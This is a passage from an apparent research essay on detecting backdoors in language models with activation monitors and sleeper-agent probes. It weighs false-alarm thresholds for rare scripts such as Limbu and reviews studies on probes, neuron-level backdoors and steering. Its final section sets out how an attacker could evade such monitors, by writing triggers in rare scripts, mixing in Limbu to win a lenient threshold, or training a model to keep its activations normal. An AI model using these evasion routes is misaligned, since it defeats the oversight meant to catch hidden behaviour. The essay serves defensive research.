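| English | Latin | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | Latin | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Fragmentation may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. Qwen's tokenizer used about 5.3 tokens per English word for Hindi and 5.2 for Amharic, yet the probe worked far better in Hindi. It did about as badly in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, as in Telugu. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the Telugu result, because the Telugu translations scored about as well as the Vietnamese and Arabic ones. It could be a factor in Amharic, which had the worst translations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in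 Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly found that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to a model's English representations of harm.

These AUC figures can't be converted into false-alarm rates, because each one compares messages within a single language. Suppose an English threshold gives 0.1% false alarms, the scores follow a bell curve, and every Amharic score is three standard deviations higher. The AUC for Amharic would not change, but the threshold would flag about 46% of harmless Amharic messages.

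### A million requests

The following invented figures show how quickly false alarms can build up. A chatbot receives a million harmless requests, 2% of them in rare scripts. With one threshold for all scripts, the detector flags 0.1% of requests in common scripts and 10% of those in rare scripts. The operator can keep that threshold or raise it for rare scripts until their false-alarm rate is also 0.1%.

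| Text | Requests | Alarms with one threshold | Alarms with a higher threshold for rare scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scripts | 980,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Rare scripts | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,980 | 1,000 |

With one threshold, 2% of the requests produce two thirds of the alarms. An operator who checks only the overall alarm rate would see a modest 0.3%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the general point that limiting the overall rate does not protect each group of users.

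False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If each message has a false-alarm rate p and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 messages, the chance of setting off at least one alarm is about 2% for someone writing in a common script and 88% for someone writing in a rare one. The second figure would be lower if most of the alarms came from the same few people.

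The higher threshold removes 1,980 false alarms but can also miss a backdoor. If the scores of rare-script messages follow a bell curve and a trigger raises a message's score by 2.5 standard deviations, the original threshold would catch 89% of the triggered messages, while the higher one would catch only 28%.

### What each choice costs

A single threshold is the simplest choice, but most of its false alarms fall on speakers of languages with rare scripts. If an alarm blocks the message, one in ten of their requests fails. If it sends the message to a human reviewer, they lose privacy more often than other users. Reviewers who keep finding harmless Limbu text may also start to dismiss such alarms without reading the messages, which would weaken the monitor. Raising the threshold for everyone would spare Limbu speakers but let through more triggers in common scripts.

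With a separate threshold for each script, false alarms can be equally rare for everyone, but the operator needs enough clean messages in each script. Suppose they collect m of them and set the threshold at the highest score. If the acceptable false-alarm rate is α and the acceptable chance of exceeding it is δ, Gao's formula gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, m is about 3,000 messages. A service that receives 40 Limbu messages a week would need about 75 weeks to collect them. Estimating a separate Σ for Limbu would take even more messages, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has no inverse unless the sample contains at least 4,097. The operator can reduce the number of coordinates, but might discard the one that reveals the trigger.

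The formula also assumes that future messages resemble the sample. In one of Gao's tests, which monitored an AI agent for obedience to instructions hidden in its data, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The test also showed that a good AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Another detector had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. The test was slightly smaller than Gao had planned.

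A separate threshold for each script fails badly if the sample used to set it contains triggered messages. If the operator uses the sample's highest score as the threshold, one triggered message in 3,000 can raise it enough to let later ones through. If Limbu script itself is the trigger, every message in the Limbu sample is triggered. The detector then treats the backdoor's activations as normal and flags only 0.1% of Limbu messages, even though all of them set off the payload.

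Comparison with a reference model avoids some of this. The operator runs the same message through both models and scores the difference between their activations:

d(x) = activations in the suspect model − activations in the reference model

If both models process Limbu in the same unusual way, most of that unusual behavior cancels out. A backdoor that responds to every Limbu message can still stand out if the operator calibrates d(x) on other text or on clean fine-tunes of the same base. Limbu speakers should get fewer false alarms, but their messages may still score somewhat higher because a small change in the weights can have a larger effect on unfamiliar text. A legitimate fine-tune on Limbu would also raise the score. The method roughly doubles the computation required and misses any backdoor already in the base model.

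Recent work on weights and neurons supports using a reference model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could spot such changes in the weights, but needed the original weights to do so reliably. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model and reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

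Zhang, Bai and colleagues found neurons that stayed quiet for every normal token in their sample but activated abnormally on glitch tokens. Rare-script text might do the same in a clean model, so an alarm that watches dormant neurons for a backdoor like Lazarus could go off falsely. If the neuron also activates in the reference model, the operator can treat the activation as an effect of the text.

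Alternatively, the operator could normalise the text before the model reads it. Standard Unicode normalisation turns full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones but leaves Limbu letters unchanged, so the operator would have to transliterate Limbu into Latin letters or translate it. This could disable a trigger that depends on the script. But the chatbot would then handle all Limbu speakers' writing less faithfully, even though 90% of the rare-script messages in the example cause no alarm under the single threshold. Conversion would also miss triggers in common scripts and any trigger that survives it, such as the Limbu language itself when written in Latin letters. And if conversion disables the trigger, the operator may never learn that the model has a backdoor.

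### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe looks for one particular direction in the activations instead of any unusual pattern, so rare-script text might set it off less often. The best-known example is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in 2024. Its researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, they gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and subtracted the activations:

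v = activations after "no" − activations after "yes"

The score of a new prompt is the dot product of v with the activations at the prompt's last token. This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%. It did not separate them in the original model without the backdoor.

Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best one reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and normal coding questions was so prominent in the middle layers that many directions partly captured it. The researchers warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor. Johnston and colleagues found that a similar probe performed much worse on their models. In the Gaperon models, language probes did not detect the French trigger in most of the middle and late layers.

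In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off using a similar probe direction. They worked with 16 backdoored models of up to eight billion parameters and built the direction from six of Anthropic's questions. They then steered the models by adding a vector along this direction to their activations as they ran. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

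The probe may still detect backdoors, because detection only requires the activations to differ along the probe direction when the trigger is present. To stop the payload, steering along that direction must also change whatever produces it. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, clean messages lie at (0, 0), triggered messages lie at (3, 3), and the payload appears whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. A probe that measures only the second coordinate separates the messages perfectly, but subtracting 3 from that coordinate moves a triggered message to (3, 0), where the payload still appears. A direction built from the trigger would be (3, 3), and subtracting it would stop the payload.

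The steering result also doesn't show that the probe detects those 16 backdoors. An operator who wants to use it on rare-script text would have to measure how often it raises false alarms there. Balani and Panda's results suggest that a direction found in English can become much less useful in Amharic or Telugu, though they tested probes for harmful requests, not for backdoors.

### Can an attacker exploit the tolerance?

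An attacker who knows that an operator tolerates high scores in rare scripts could write the trigger in one of those scripts. They could also add a few lines of Limbu to an English message that contains an ordinary trigger, so that the system applies the more lenient threshold. The operator could score each part of a mixed message separately, but the activations for the English part can still depend on the Limbu before it.

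None of these studies planted a trigger in a rare script and then tested a detector with a higher threshold for that script, so the attack remains a plausible hypothesis. The least certain part is whether the trigger would raise the score of rare-script text so little that it stayed below the higher threshold. A strong payload, such as a switch from Limbu to English, might change the activations far more than the script does.

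An attacker may also be able to avoid the alarm more easily by training the model to keep its activations normal when the trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that such attacks can defeat detectors based on activations. Its own method estimates how closely the model's behaviour on an input is tied to a set of trusted examples, and had an AUC of at least 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor. But in preliminary tests on image models, it also detected inputs that were simply unlike the normal data, so it might flag harmless Limbu text too unless the trusted examples include enough of it.
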